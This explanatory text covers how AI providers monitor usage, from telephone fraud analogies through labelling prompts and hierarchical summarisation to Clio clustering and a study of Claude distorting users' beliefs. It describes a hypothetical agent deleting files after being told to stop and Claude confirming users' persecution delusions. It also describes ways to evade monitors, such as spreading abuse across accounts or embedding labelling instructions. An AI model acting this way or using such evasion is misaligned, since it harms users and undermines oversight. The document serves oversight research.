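AT&T looked for people who used the phone network without intending to pay. Its first systems set off an alarm when an account made too many calls, or too many minutes of calls, within a set period. A limit low enough to catch fraud on a small shop's line set off constant alarms for a large company, so engineers added separate limits for each hour, weekday and country. One system eventually had about 30,000 limits. Fraudsters learned to keep their calls short at first and lengthen them if nobody noticed.

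In the late 1990s AT&T replaced the common limits with a profile of each customer, about 500 bytes long, covering habits such as calling hours, call lengths and countries called. Software compared every new call with the customer's profile and a general profile of fraud. If the call looked more like the customer's usual calls, the software updated the customer's profile. If it looked much more like fraud, the software raised the account's fraud score, which faded day by day unless new evidence arrived. The anomaly scores for AI accounts described earlier lack the comparison with fraud and measure only how unusual an account is. A customer's first call to a daughter who has moved abroad, for example, is unusual but need not look like fraud.

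The profiles did not capture who was calling whom. For that, three AT&T researchers, Cortes, Pregibon and Volinsky, in *Communities of Interest*, built a small map of contacts for each number on the network. Every night the software added up the day's calls between each pair of numbers and blended the result with the existing map:

new weight = 0.85 × old weight + 0.15 × today's calls

If a customer called a new number ten times in one day, that number entered the map with a weight of 1.5. If the calls then stopped, the weight shrank by 15% a day, leaving less than 1% after a month. The software kept only the nine strongest contacts in each direction and combined the rest into a single entry, "other". Most homes had no more than nine long-distance contacts, and the limit also removed misdialled calls.

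A week after a new account opened, the software mapped its contacts and their contacts, and marked every number that investigators had already found to be fraudulent. It then ranked new accounts by how much fraud surrounded them. Investigators checked 105 of these cases and found that accounts with more known fraudsters around them were more likely to be fraudulent, though the relation was noisy. The result covers only the cases the researchers sent to investigators, so it doesn't show how much fraud there was among the other accounts.

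Becker and colleagues explain why association worked so well against one type of fraud. The owners of adult chat lines would open a toll-free number while posing as another business, such as a flower shop, leave the bill unpaid, and start again under a new false name once AT&T cut them off. The owner was hard to trace, but his customers soon began calling the new line, and a "flower shop" whose callers had all used the last fraudulent chat line stood out. The callers themselves had not necessarily done anything wrong, which is a good reason to treat such a link only as grounds for a closer look.

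The maps could also identify someone who returned under a stolen identity after AT&T had cut them off, because that person would probably still call the same friends. Cortes and colleagues compared each day's tens of thousands of new accounts with a library of the 1,000 most recent fraudulent ones, which took tens of millions of comparisons. A shared contact counted for more if few other people called it. Two accounts that call the same private number in a small town may well belong to one person, but many unrelated people call a big customer service line.

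AT&T had several advantages over the NSA. The fraud was committed through phone calls, so the evidence was in the call records and the billing department. Fraudsters had to keep calling to make money. Investigators rang customers and checked backgrounds, and on some projects returned their verdicts the same day, which gave the statisticians a steady supply of confirmed examples. Millions of customers also read their bills and complained about calls they had not made, so AT&T had at least a rough idea of how much fraud it was missing.

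Even so, the company did not let software disconnect a customer on suspicion alone. The same pattern of calls could be fraud for one customer and ordinary business for another, and a wrong guess could leave a firm without telephone service.

### When the caller's number is false

All of this depends on the recorded numbers being accurate. People who make robocalls, automated calls that play a recording, can put any number in the caller's field. In *Who's Calling?*, Prasad, Bouma-Sims and colleagues (2020) tested how useful metadata still was. For 11 months they ran a honeypot, a set of up to 66,606 phone lines that belonged to nobody, so practically every call was a wrong number or a nuisance.

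Metadata was enough to track the volume of unwanted calls over time and to find sudden bursts of them. It was also enough to measure wangiri, a fraud in which the caller hangs up after a ring or so and hopes the victim will call back an expensive number. Wangiri calls are very short, so the fraud can be detected from their timing.

The researchers needed audio recordings to find out which calls came from the same operation. Robocallers changed their false number after each use to avoid being blocked, according to the telecoms news site Commsrisk, so grouping calls by number would have split one campaign into thousands of groups. The team answered and recorded some of the calls, then used software to match nearly identical recordings. Prasad (2020), in a poster also called *Who's Calling?*, reports more than 1,000 campaigns among over two million calls and points out that false numbers don't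 affect the method.

Matching recordings shows that two calls belong to the same campaign, but not what the callers are selling. The team's next system, SnorCall, therefore transcribed each campaign and labelled its content. According to an article from USENIX, the computing association that published both papers, the team used it on more than a million robocalls over 23 months. A honeypot receives only calls made to its own lines, so *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) compared several independent collections to test how reliable such findings are.

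Audio matching relies on scammers replaying the same recording, so it would do little against a caller, human or AI, who words each call differently. Scam Detection, which Google was extending on its Pixel phones in 2025, doesn't need repetition but, like SnorCall, depends on the content of calls. A model on the phone analyses the conversation as it happens and warns the owner of suspected scams, and the audio stays on the device.

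### Applying the lessons to AI services

A map of who contacts whom on ChatGPT would be useless, because every user talks to the same machine. Providers can instead link accounts through shared payment cards, devices and network addresses, as Anthropic did with the distillation accounts, but they run into the pharmacy problem again. Suppose a provider bans the man who was defrauding the widow and finds that his card also paid for three other accounts, which is a strong first hop. If one of those accounts has connected from a university network, the second hop takes in 20,000 students. AT&T's cut, which would keep only the nine strongest links of each card or network, would remove almost all the students from the map.

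AT&T could recognise a debtor who returned under a new name because he still called the same friends. A banned chatbot user who returns with a new card, phone and address is harder to recognise because he has no such contacts in the records. His requests may still resemble his old ones, but only software that reads them can detect this.

AI agents partly restore the missing field, because an agent that sends an email or logs in to a website contacts someone, and the destination is much like a number called. The OpenTelemetry standard treats the instructions given to a tool, which often include the destination, as content and leaves them out of the log by default. A provider could record destinations as metadata, then use them to connect accounts whose agents write to the same victims or send stolen files to the same server. It could also learn that a customer's agent had written to a cardiologist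 and a pharmacy, and the Stanford study showed that contacts like these can reveal a medical condition.

Providers will have many confirmed examples of some harms and few of others. The owner of a stolen AI account may find strange charges on a bill, as AT&T's customers did, and complain. The widow gets no bill from the provider, and she may never learn that she was deceived. If she does, she can't tell whether an AI system wrote the letters, or which one. Software trained on complaints will therefore get better at detecting stolen accounts but improve little at detecting romance fraud.

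The largest difference is that an AI provider normally holds the content. The NSA could not go back and listen to the calls in a chain, so following any lead meant investigating a person. A provider can have a model read a suspect account's conversations within seconds and pass the worst to a human reviewer. This takes so little effort that leads too weak to justify a telephone investigation may be worth following. Under zero data retention, the old conversations are gone and the provider is in nearly the same position as the NSA, though its software can still examine whatever the account sends next.

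## Labelling and summarising individual conversations

A provider that holds a conversation's text can have a model label or summarise it, instead of guessing the subject from the conversation's timing or contacts. How useful the result is depends largely on what the provider asks the model.

### Questions and permitted answers

A prompt, the instructions given to the model, usually contains a question, a list of permitted answers and some examples. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) includes most of the prompts used to label ChatGPT messages for OpenAI, and a programmer known as cipherself copied them into *openai-classifier-prompts* (2025). For one label, the model decides whether a message seems likely to be related to work and may answer only 1 (as for "rewrite this HR complaint") or 0 (as for "does ice reduce pimples?").

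For another label, the model picks one of 24 categories, such as translation, cooking, or relationships and personal reflection. It uses "unclear" when the conversation doesn't show what the user wants, and "other" when the request is clear but fits nothing on the list. An overseer should count these two separately. A rise in "other" may mean that people have found a new use for the product, harmful or not, while a rise in "unclear" may only mean that more people are sending messages without a clear request, such as "hi".

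The labelling model also reads any commands in the user's messages, so a user could try to get a request mislabelled by adding an instruction to label it as cooking. OpenAI's work prompt therefore tells the model not to follow instructions or run code that it finds in the conversation. The topic prompt in cipherself's copy has no such instruction.

These prompts would do little to expose the man who is defrauding the widow. His love letters count as personal writing, as does a birthday note for a girlfriend, one of OpenAI's own examples. They would probably count as unrelated to work. A third label separates asking, doing and expressing, and the letters count as "doing" because he wants the model to produce something.

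An overseer has to ask about harm to find it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) did this for one narrow risk, using a prompt adapted from Microsoft's research on its Copilot assistant. A model read 179,057 ChatGPT conversations and scored each from 1 to 5 for how easily its health details could identify the user. It also put each conversation into one of seven categories, based on the most serious risk it found. If a user gives both a medical record number and an HIV diagnosis in one conversation, the category totals therefore count only the more serious disclosure.

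Asking a separate question about each harm avoids this problem, and Anthropic can run several classifiers on a conversation at once. Some classifiers follow a written prompt, and others have had extra training for the task. A safety team can rewrite a prompt the day it hears of a new scam, but extra training requires examples of the scam first.

### A short structured record

Labels and summaries can go into one form, which the model fills in for every conversation. The table shows a form an overseer might design, with the answers for the romance fraud.

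| Field | Permitted answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wanted | One sentence, with no names, addresses or account numbers | Affectionate letters to an older person met online, a request for money, and wording to avoid a bank's questions |
| What the AI system did | One sentence | Wrote all of the letters |
| Possible harm | A list of harms, "other harm", "too little to judge" or "nothing notable" | Financial fraud |
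| Severity | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Evidence | Up to three message numbers | 9, 17, 23 |

The second field covers cases where the AI system misbehaves even though the user asked for nothing wrong. The last field lets an authorised reviewer check the claim without reading all 26 messages.

"Nothing notable" should be by far the most common answer, since it is the right one for nearly all of the hypothetical service's million daily conversations. If the form requires a concern every time, the model will probably invent some, and reviewers will have to sort them from the real ones. The form also needs a different answer for conversations too short to judge, and the software should record when the model failed to run. Otherwise an overseer may take a blank field as a sign of safety.

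Identifying details are easier to keep out of labels than out of summaries. A model that may answer only 1 or 0 cannot pass on a name. OpenAI's researchers also used software to remove personal information before the labelling model received the message. In Microsoft's *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), filters removed phone numbers, email addresses, ZIP codes, social security numbers and credit card numbers, and analysts then worked from files that held only labels and measurements. Such numbers and addresses are easy to find because they have a regular format. A phrase like "the only midwife on the island" has no such format, and it could end up in a free-text summary unless the summarising model recognises that it might identify someone and leaves it out.

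Removing details can also remove evidence. If 30 accounts all tell their victims to send money to the same bank account, the bank account number is the best link between them. According to *Download data and methodology*, OpenAI's current method for publishing usage data goes further and detaches each message from its account before labelling it. That protects users well in a study of general habits, but a safety team couldn't work that way because it couldn't find the account behind an alarming label.

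### What the ChatGPT study could show about harm

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and used a model to label one message from each, and no researcher saw any of the text. They also gave the model up to ten earlier messages, because a message such as "10 more" can't be understood on its own.

They found that 73% of messages in June 2025 had nothing to do with work, up from 53% a year earlier. Only 1.9% of messages in the sample were about relationships and personal reflection, a share they called fairly small. ChatGPT's consumer plans handled about 2.6 billion messages a day that month, so 1.9% would be about 50 million a day. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reported the same figure alongside growing concern about people who develop harmful thoughts after long hours with chatbots. The 1.9% doesn't show whether that concern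 is justified, because it includes questions about anniversary dinners as well as messages from people losing touch with reality, without distinguishing between them.

The sample also excluded users who gave their age as under 18, conversations that users had deleted, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. These exclusions are sensible for economists, but they remove many of the people an overseer would worry about most: children, people who delete conversations to hide evidence, and abusers whom OpenAI had already caught.

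One label came closer to measuring how users fared. A model judged from the user's next message whether the user seemed satisfied with the answer. Self-expression, which includes relationships and role play, had the highest ratio of good ratings to bad of any topic, at more than seven to one. But satisfaction is a poor guide to harm of this kind, because the lonely man whose chatbot encourages him to distrust his family might be satisfied with every reply.

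The researchers could not check the labels on their own data without reading it, so they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to share them. People labelled some of these conversations, and the researchers compared their labels with the model's. They report that the two correlated highly. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post named after the study, points out that the check covered only 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for satisfaction. Agreement on satisfaction was too low for the human labels to show whether the model's were right.

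WildChat is also unrepresentative. *How people use ChatGPT*, which collected full conversation histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that WildChat overstates programming by a factor of four to seven. The 149 conversations probably included too few of the personal chats in which a label for distress or manipulation would matter. The sample is also too small to test labels for rarer harms. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, 149 random ones have about a one in 70 chance of including any, so testers have to add harmful examples deliberately.

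Thoughtful Technologist also invented a conversation that was entirely about work but ended with a casual remark, and the work prompt labelled it 0. This matters less for the study than the post suggests, because the researchers chose a message at random from each conversation. It matters more to an overseer who uses the prompt to label whole conversations, because someone who has received instructions for making a poison may well finish by typing "thanks".

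OpenAI now publishes these labels regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) has figures up to September 2026, so an outside researcher could notice a growing topic. The data leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they cover little of the work in which an agent might delete the wrong files.

### Topics by hour and device

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's study of Copilot, combined labels with metadata. The researchers took a random sample of about 144,000 conversations a day from January to September 2025, or 37.5 million in all, excluding business and school accounts. A model gave each conversation one of 30 topics and, separately, one of 11 intents, such as searching or seeking advice. Both lists had a "none" option for when the model was too unsure, such as when a user typed only "Hi Copilot". The researchers also had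 each conversation's date, time, country and device type, but they did not see the conversations themselves.

The combination showed patterns that neither part would have shown alone. On phones, health was the most common topic at every hour and in every month. On desktop computers, work and career ranked first between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Religion and philosophy ranked higher at night, and conversations about relationships spiked on Valentine's Day.

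A provider could use patterns like these to plan its safety work. If people ask health questions on their phones at all hours, a warning to ring their doctor's surgery won't help for much of the day, when the surgery is closed. An overseer might also want to know the normal pattern before setting an alarm, since a jump in relationship conversations on Valentine's Day isn't evidence of a new romance scam.

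The study gives ranks, though, and a topic can rise in rank while its numbers fall. Suppose that at 9 p.m. there are 10,000 conversations about work and 3,000 about religion, and at 3 a.m. there are 500 about work and 900 about religion. Religion now ranks above work, even though the number of conversations about it has fallen by 70%. An overseer could not work out from the published ranks how many people turn to Copilot in distress at night.

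None of the 30 topics is a harm. The woman who asked about painkillers would appear under health, with an intent of searching or advice, whether or not the dose she received was safe. A person thinking about suicide might appear under "Personal Growth and Wellness", which covers both mental health and self-improvement. The study also reports no check of the labels' accuracy. In a post about the study, also called *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) say that the system extracts only a summary of each conversation and gets the topic and intent from that. If so, the labels can't reflect anything the summary leaves out.

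Topic labels can still direct closer study. Microsoft AI's *Health Check* followed up the finding about phones by examining over half a million health conversations from January 2026. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) adapted Microsoft's list of twelve health intents to sort real conversations from four countries and study the safety of the advice. Labels can be used to find the conversations about medicines, but a person or a model then has to read the answers to judge whether they are safe.

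Whether a conversation is unusual also depends on the product. A love letter is ordinary on a consumer chatbot but would stand out in a bank's office software. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) estimates that 82% to 89% of the use of Microsoft's workplace chat assistant is for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT.

### Summarising an account in layers

Labelling each conversation separately misses harm that only appears across many conversations. Anthropic ran into this problem in October 2024, when it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Sumers and colleagues, who described the company's solution in February 2025, give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site, or might be running a click farm, which produces fake clicks on adverts so that advertisers pay for visitors who do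 not exist.

A classifier that scores one interaction at a time gives the same low score to both. Adding up its results does not help, because 400 clicks that each look harmless give a violation rate of zero. Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation instead summarises each interaction and then summarises those summaries.

In the first step, a model reads one interaction, meaning everything sent to Claude and Claude's reply. This can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots. The model summarises it in a few hundred tokens, under headings such as the user's intent, the real-world results, and the languages that appeared. Anthropic keeps the exact prompt secret so that users can't write messages designed to fool the summariser.

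The second step usually covers one account. At 300 tokens each, 500 summaries come to 150,000 tokens, which a model can read at once. The model then writes a report that breaks down the account's activity by type and analyses possible harms. The prompt defines several tiers of harm, with examples of each, and the model assigns a tier that helps decide which reports people should read. The model cites representative interactions to support its conclusions.

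The table follows two invented accounts through these steps.

| Stage | Software tester | Click farm |
|---|---|---|
| One interaction | Claude opens a page and clicks a button | Claude opens a page and clicks a button |
| Score from an ordinary classifier | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Account summary | 400 clicks on one company's site, with a note of each error | 400 clicks on adverts across 380 sites, leaving each page at once |
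| Harm tier | None | Advertising fraud |
| Citations | Not needed | Interactions 12, 147 and 305 |

A member of Anthropic's Safeguards team then reads the account summary. If the reviewer agrees that it points to a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample helps because a model that has wrongly labelled an account as a click farm will cite the interactions that look most like click farming. If the reviewer confirms the violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user. The team also compared the harm tiers with the reviewers' verdicts and adjusted the prompt to improve the tiers.

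An operator could weaken the method by spreading 400 clicks over 40 accounts, because a summary of only ten clicks per account would not stand out. The provider would then have to link the accounts before summarising them as a group. Tamkin and colleagues' Clio, which groups conversations from many users, is another way to find such coordinated misuse.

### How good the summaries were

The second step depends entirely on the first, so members of the Safeguards team checked interaction summaries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the originals. The interactions came from real traffic and from tests by red-teamers, people who deliberately try to misuse the system. The reviewers rated each summary on a four-point scale for accuracy (whether the model made anything up) and completeness (whether it left out anything important). They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete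 enough, to decide whether there was harm. A rating of "Mostly" was enough to pass for accuracy, so passing summaries could still contain minor errors.

That is good enough for finding a click farm. If 20 of 500 summaries contain serious errors, the other 480 still show the pattern. But if an account makes one dangerous request among 500 ordinary ones, a serious error in a single summary could hide it, and the averages don't show whether summaries of rare, harmful interactions are as good as the rest.

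The account summaries were harder to score because they contain more inference. Sumers and colleagues call them "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns", based on the team's experience reviewing them, but give no percentage.

Anthropic gave the model a specification of possible harms and told it to flag other plainly harmful behaviour as well. The model flagged an unlisted harm, attempts to buy components and explosive precursors (chemicals used to make explosives). A classifier trained only on the listed harms might have dismissed these as shopping. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that the method would notice a harm nobody has described before, because any capable model would have learned in training that buying bomb ingredients is dangerous. Apart from known red-teamers, the worst behaviour Anthropic reported seeing was a limited amount of advertising spam on online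 marketplaces, which suggests that the would-be buyers were testers rather than real criminals.

### Attention and privacy

The main saving is in reviewers' time. If the harm tiers flagged 200 accounts a day in the hypothetical service, and each took ten minutes to review, the work would take 33 hours, compared with about 33,000 hours to read every conversation.

The benefit to privacy is smaller. Strangers read fewer innocent people's conversations, but a report on everything a person has done with an AI system may be more revealing than any single conversation it covers. Anthropic therefore restricts access to the summaries as it does to the original text, and only its Safeguards team uses the system. Business customers and researchers who aren't allowed to read the conversations can't read the summaries either. In the ChatGPT and Copilot studies, by contrast, the researchers saw only the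 labels.

### Later uses of the method

Sumers and colleagues were already extending the method to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, areas where specialists are still working out what misuse would look like. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* reports that by August 2025 Anthropic was also using it to detect influence operations, in which many individually ordinary posts serve one hidden campaign.

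The blogger Luca Vaudano describes an Anthropic report on misuse that names Clio and hierarchical summarisation as research behind the company's detection work. In one case, a user began with a simple script generator and ended with a graphical tool for producing malware that security software would not detect. An account summary can capture this progression, whereas a label on the first conversation would probably have been "computer programming".

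Anthropic's May 2025 report on its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, meant for models that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction, lists offline monitoring alongside real-time classifiers. Offline monitoring examines conversations after they end, using labels, summaries or both. A later Anthropic risk report also lists automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code inside the company, where the concern includes what Claude itself might do. If an agent deleted files from a shared drive even though an employee had told it to stop, the 2025 method's heading for real-world outcomes would cover the deletion, but the summary would also have to mention the employee's instruction.

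## Grouping conversations across many users

A provider has to compare conversations from different users to notice a click farm that spreads its work over 40 accounts. Software can do this by clustering similar summaries and counting what is in each cluster. The best-documented tool for this is Tamkin and colleagues' Clio, now called Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026). Unlike a classifier, it doesn't need a list of topics or harms written in advance.

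### From conversation to cluster

A run starts with a random sample of conversations. An analyst who cares about one subject, such as an election, can have a small model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation and drop the ones that don't fit. The table shows the remaining steps, using the example of the man who is defrauding the widow.

| Step | What happens | The romance fraud |
|---|---|---|
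| Attributes | Software counts the messages, and a model answers set questions | 26 messages, in English. Request: affectionate letters to an older person met online, and a message asking for money |
| Embedding | Another model turns the request into a list of 768 numbers | A position near other requests for love letters |
| k-means clustering | Software assigns the position to the nearest cluster | A cluster of 3,140 conversations |
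| Minimum size | Software drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts | Passes, with 2,875 accounts |
| Title | A model names the cluster from a sample of its summaries | "Write romantic and personal letters" |
| Hierarchy | A model places the cluster under broader ones | "Help with personal writing", then "Write and edit text" |
| Privacy check | A model scores the title and description from 1 (identifies someone) to 5 (identifies nobody) | Passes, with a score of 5 |

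When asked what the user requested, the model answers in at most two sentences and leaves out all proper nouns, including names and places. It is instructed to be specific about harmful topics and to assume neither good nor bad faith. The analyst's question determines how conversations are grouped. For example, a question about prompt style could group accounts that all use the same elaborate prompt, whatever they ask for.

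An embedding is a list of numbers that gives a text a position in space, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. "Write a love letter" and "help me tell my girlfriend how I feel" should be near each other even though they share no words.

The analyst then chooses the number of clusters, k. The k-means method starts with k points, called centres, and assigns each summary to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, reassigns the summaries, and repeats until little changes. Each round reduces this total, or leaves it the same:

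total = sum of (distance from each summary to its cluster's centre)²

Every conversation goes into exactly one cluster, even if it fits none of them well. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations blend into one another rather than forming separate groups, so the borders between clusters are partly arbitrary. The fraudster is grouped with people in love when k is small, but a larger k might put the frauds in a cluster of their own if enough fraudsters make similar requests. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

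Claude writes a cluster's title by comparing 50 random summaries from inside the cluster with the 50 nearest from outside it and looking for what distinguishes them. Suppose 20 of the 3,140 conversations about letters are romance frauds. There is about a 27% chance that the random 50 include even one, and one fraud among 49 love letters probably wouldn't change the title.

A large run produces thousands of clusters, too many to read as a list, so Claude arranges them in levels. The number of clusters shrinks by a constant ratio from each level to the next:

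ratio = (clusters at the top ÷ clusters at the bottom)^(1 ÷ (levels − 1))

If a three-level hierarchy has 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, each level has about a tenth as many clusters as the one below, so the middle level has about 100. Analysts can browse the clusters as a tree or a map, and colour them by another attribute, such as how fast each is growing or how often Claude refused.

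A cluster must meet a minimum number of accounts as well as conversations, because one person could fill a large cluster alone. Anthropic now merges some clusters that are too small, so a published cluster can combine unrelated activities.

### Tests and cost

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether Clio could recover a known mix of topics. They had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations, spread evenly over 15 languages and covering 20 categories such as financial planning. Clio summarised and clustered these without access to the categories. The researchers then gave it the categories and had it assign each cluster to the best match. Clio put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy was lowest in Georgian, at about 93%.

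A companion test matters more to an overseer. Accuracy fell to 84% on its 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. The researchers think Claude's reluctance to write or discuss such material explains part of the drop, and that some categories overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

In both tests the categories were large, averaging about 1,000 conversations, so the results are weak evidence of how well Clio would detect a harm that makes up one conversation in 10,000. Giving Clio the list of categories also made the task easier. When Clio created its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in a group called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

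Staff also checked real conversations by hand and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Errors usually occurred in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests but tended to keep the more harmful ones, which suits a safety team. Across 5,904 assignments to clusters, an average of 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there. Titles were accurate for 99% of clusters from ordinary traffic and 96% from flagged traffic, where the most common fault was a title too vague about the type of harm.

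The researchers estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Of that, $45 paid for a small model to read and summarise the conversations. At the same rate, clustering all of the hypothetical service's million conversations would cost about $490 a day. But the estimate assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. A 100,000-token agent session would cost about 50 times as much to read, so a provider whose customers mostly run agents would have to spend far more or take a smaller sample.

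### What Anthropic found with it

In late September 2024, Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Many accounts were asking Claude for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, and a shop owner might send the same request, but the cluster of similar conversations was suspiciously large. Investigators investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them.

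Another large cluster came from many accounts that used the same complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic forbids this but doesn't usually ban an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. A third investigation began with heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

Tamkin and colleagues say that several of these networks used formats that would have evaded simple text matching, which looks for repeated wording, whereas Clio grouped them by meaning. The robocall researchers faced the same problem with callers who reword each call, and embeddings partly solve it.

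Anthropic also used Clio when it did not know what to look for. When Claude first became able to operate a computer, Anthropic's staff clustered a large sample of sessions in which it did so, used the results to refine their safety measures, and acted against some accounts. Before the 2024 US election, they clustered conversations about American politics. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit.

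These are real successes, but Anthropic did not publish how many accounts it removed or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be false alarms, so outsiders cannot calculate the method's precision. Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone, and authorised staff review the conversations first.

### Checking the classifiers

Clusters can also help a provider find mistakes in its other safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score each of 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. For each cluster, they compared the average score with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, which means that one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other and leaves plenty of disagreement to investigate.

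| Cluster | What the classifiers did | Likely reason, where Anthropic gives one |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on the user's own résumé | Flagged too often | Personal details resemble an attempt to track someone |
| Programming questions related to security | Flagged too often | The classifiers mistook them for hacking attempts |
| Combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons | Flagged too often | Not given |
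| Translation of sexually explicit text | Often missed | Not given |
| Uncensored novels with extreme sex and violence | Flagged 60% | Not given |
| Unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes | Flagged 31% | Not given |

The safety team learns from a missed flag which kind of conversation to add to the classifier's training examples. The user did not necessarily get what they wanted, because Claude may have refused.

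The comparison treats Claude's concern score as correct. On 200 conversations, the score ranked cases much as human reviewers did, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But if Claude and the classifiers overlook the same harm, the cluster gets a low score on both and the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

Averages can also hide a harm. If Claude gave the 20 romance frauds a score of 4 and the other 3,120 conversations in their cluster a score of 1, the cluster's average would be 1.02. The researchers left clusters below 1.75 off their published chart to keep it legible. An overseer who wants to find small groups of abusers should also count the high scores in each cluster.

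### Two versions of the tool

All of this safety work required turning off some of Clio's privacy protections. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls the safety team's tool "a different version of Clio".

| | Research run | Safety run |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cluster size | Yes | No |
| Automated privacy check on clusters | Yes | No |
| Can staff trace a cluster to accounts? | No | Yes |
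| Who sees the results | Analysts, and sometimes the public | A small number of authorised staff |

The version that caught abusers was therefore different from the research version, which protects privacy. The resale case involved only "several accounts", and a minimum number of accounts might have hidden them. The spam network was probably large enough to meet the minimum, but an analyst using the research version would have seen only a cluster of requests for search keywords and could not have told whether they came from one operator or from hundreds of marketing departments.

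Anthropic has been open about the difference and has sound reasons for it, since a safety team must be able to identify an account to close it. The distinction matters most to a regulator or business customer who hears that one tool both finds abuse and conceals identities, because no single run does both.

### Harms that do not form a cluster

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, such as "a single example of extreme misuse". Their cost estimate assumes 1,000 clusters for 100,000 conversations, an average of 100 each. A sample of 100,000 conversations from the hypothetical service would contain about ten seriously harmful ones. If these concern different harms, each joins the nearest cluster, so a question about making a poison might be grouped with chemistry homework. Even if all ten were about poison, they would make up only a tenth of an average-sized cluster.

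Clustering all the traffic instead of a sample would not solve this on its own. Harmful conversations and homework questions would both increase tenfold, so the analyst would also have to raise k and then look through many more clusters. A safety run has no minimum cluster size, so it could show a cluster of ten, but only if k-means had created one.

Clio also can't establish what a user intends, because someone can lie about the purpose of a request or divide it among several companies' models. The hackers who told Claude that they were testing their clients' defences would probably have shared a cluster with real security testers. The tool doesn't show what happened after the conversation either, such as whether the widow sent any money.

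For these reasons, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. A map of a million conversations could have no cluster for romance fraud and still contain 20 cases grouped with love letters, or several hundred spread over many other clusters.

### Looking for harm done by the AI

The networks that Anthropic removed were all cases of misuse by people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for conversations in which Claude itself might harm the user. They studied three kinds of "disempowerment". In reality distortion, the AI leads someone towards false beliefs. In value judgment distortion, a person lets the AI decide what is right or wrong. In action distortion, a person hands over personal decisions to the AI, for instance by sending a partner whatever message it writes.

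A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or does next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. They sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical tasks, and those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for every kind of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, such as the user's vulnerability or attachment to the AI. The researchers used these ratings to calculate rates. To see what the conversations were like, they had Opus summarise the relevant behaviour in each one and used software to cluster the summaries.

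Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases in a post about the study.

| Potential harm | What a severe case looks like | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion as fact | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically relies on Claude for moral judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

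Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in 1 in 70 to 1 in 50 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but fewer than 1% of those on software development.

One cluster closely resembles the case of the lonely man whose chatbot encourages him to distrust his family. Users suspected that someone was watching or persecuting them, and Claude agreed, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". It treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of plots involving relatives, colleagues or the government. Metadata would show only that the conversations were long, and their topic label might be "relationships". The researchers found the pattern because they asked what the AI had done.

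The researchers could not have relied on user complaints to find potentially harmful conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. People who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversation highly.

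The researchers also searched the December sample for signs that harm had already happened. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

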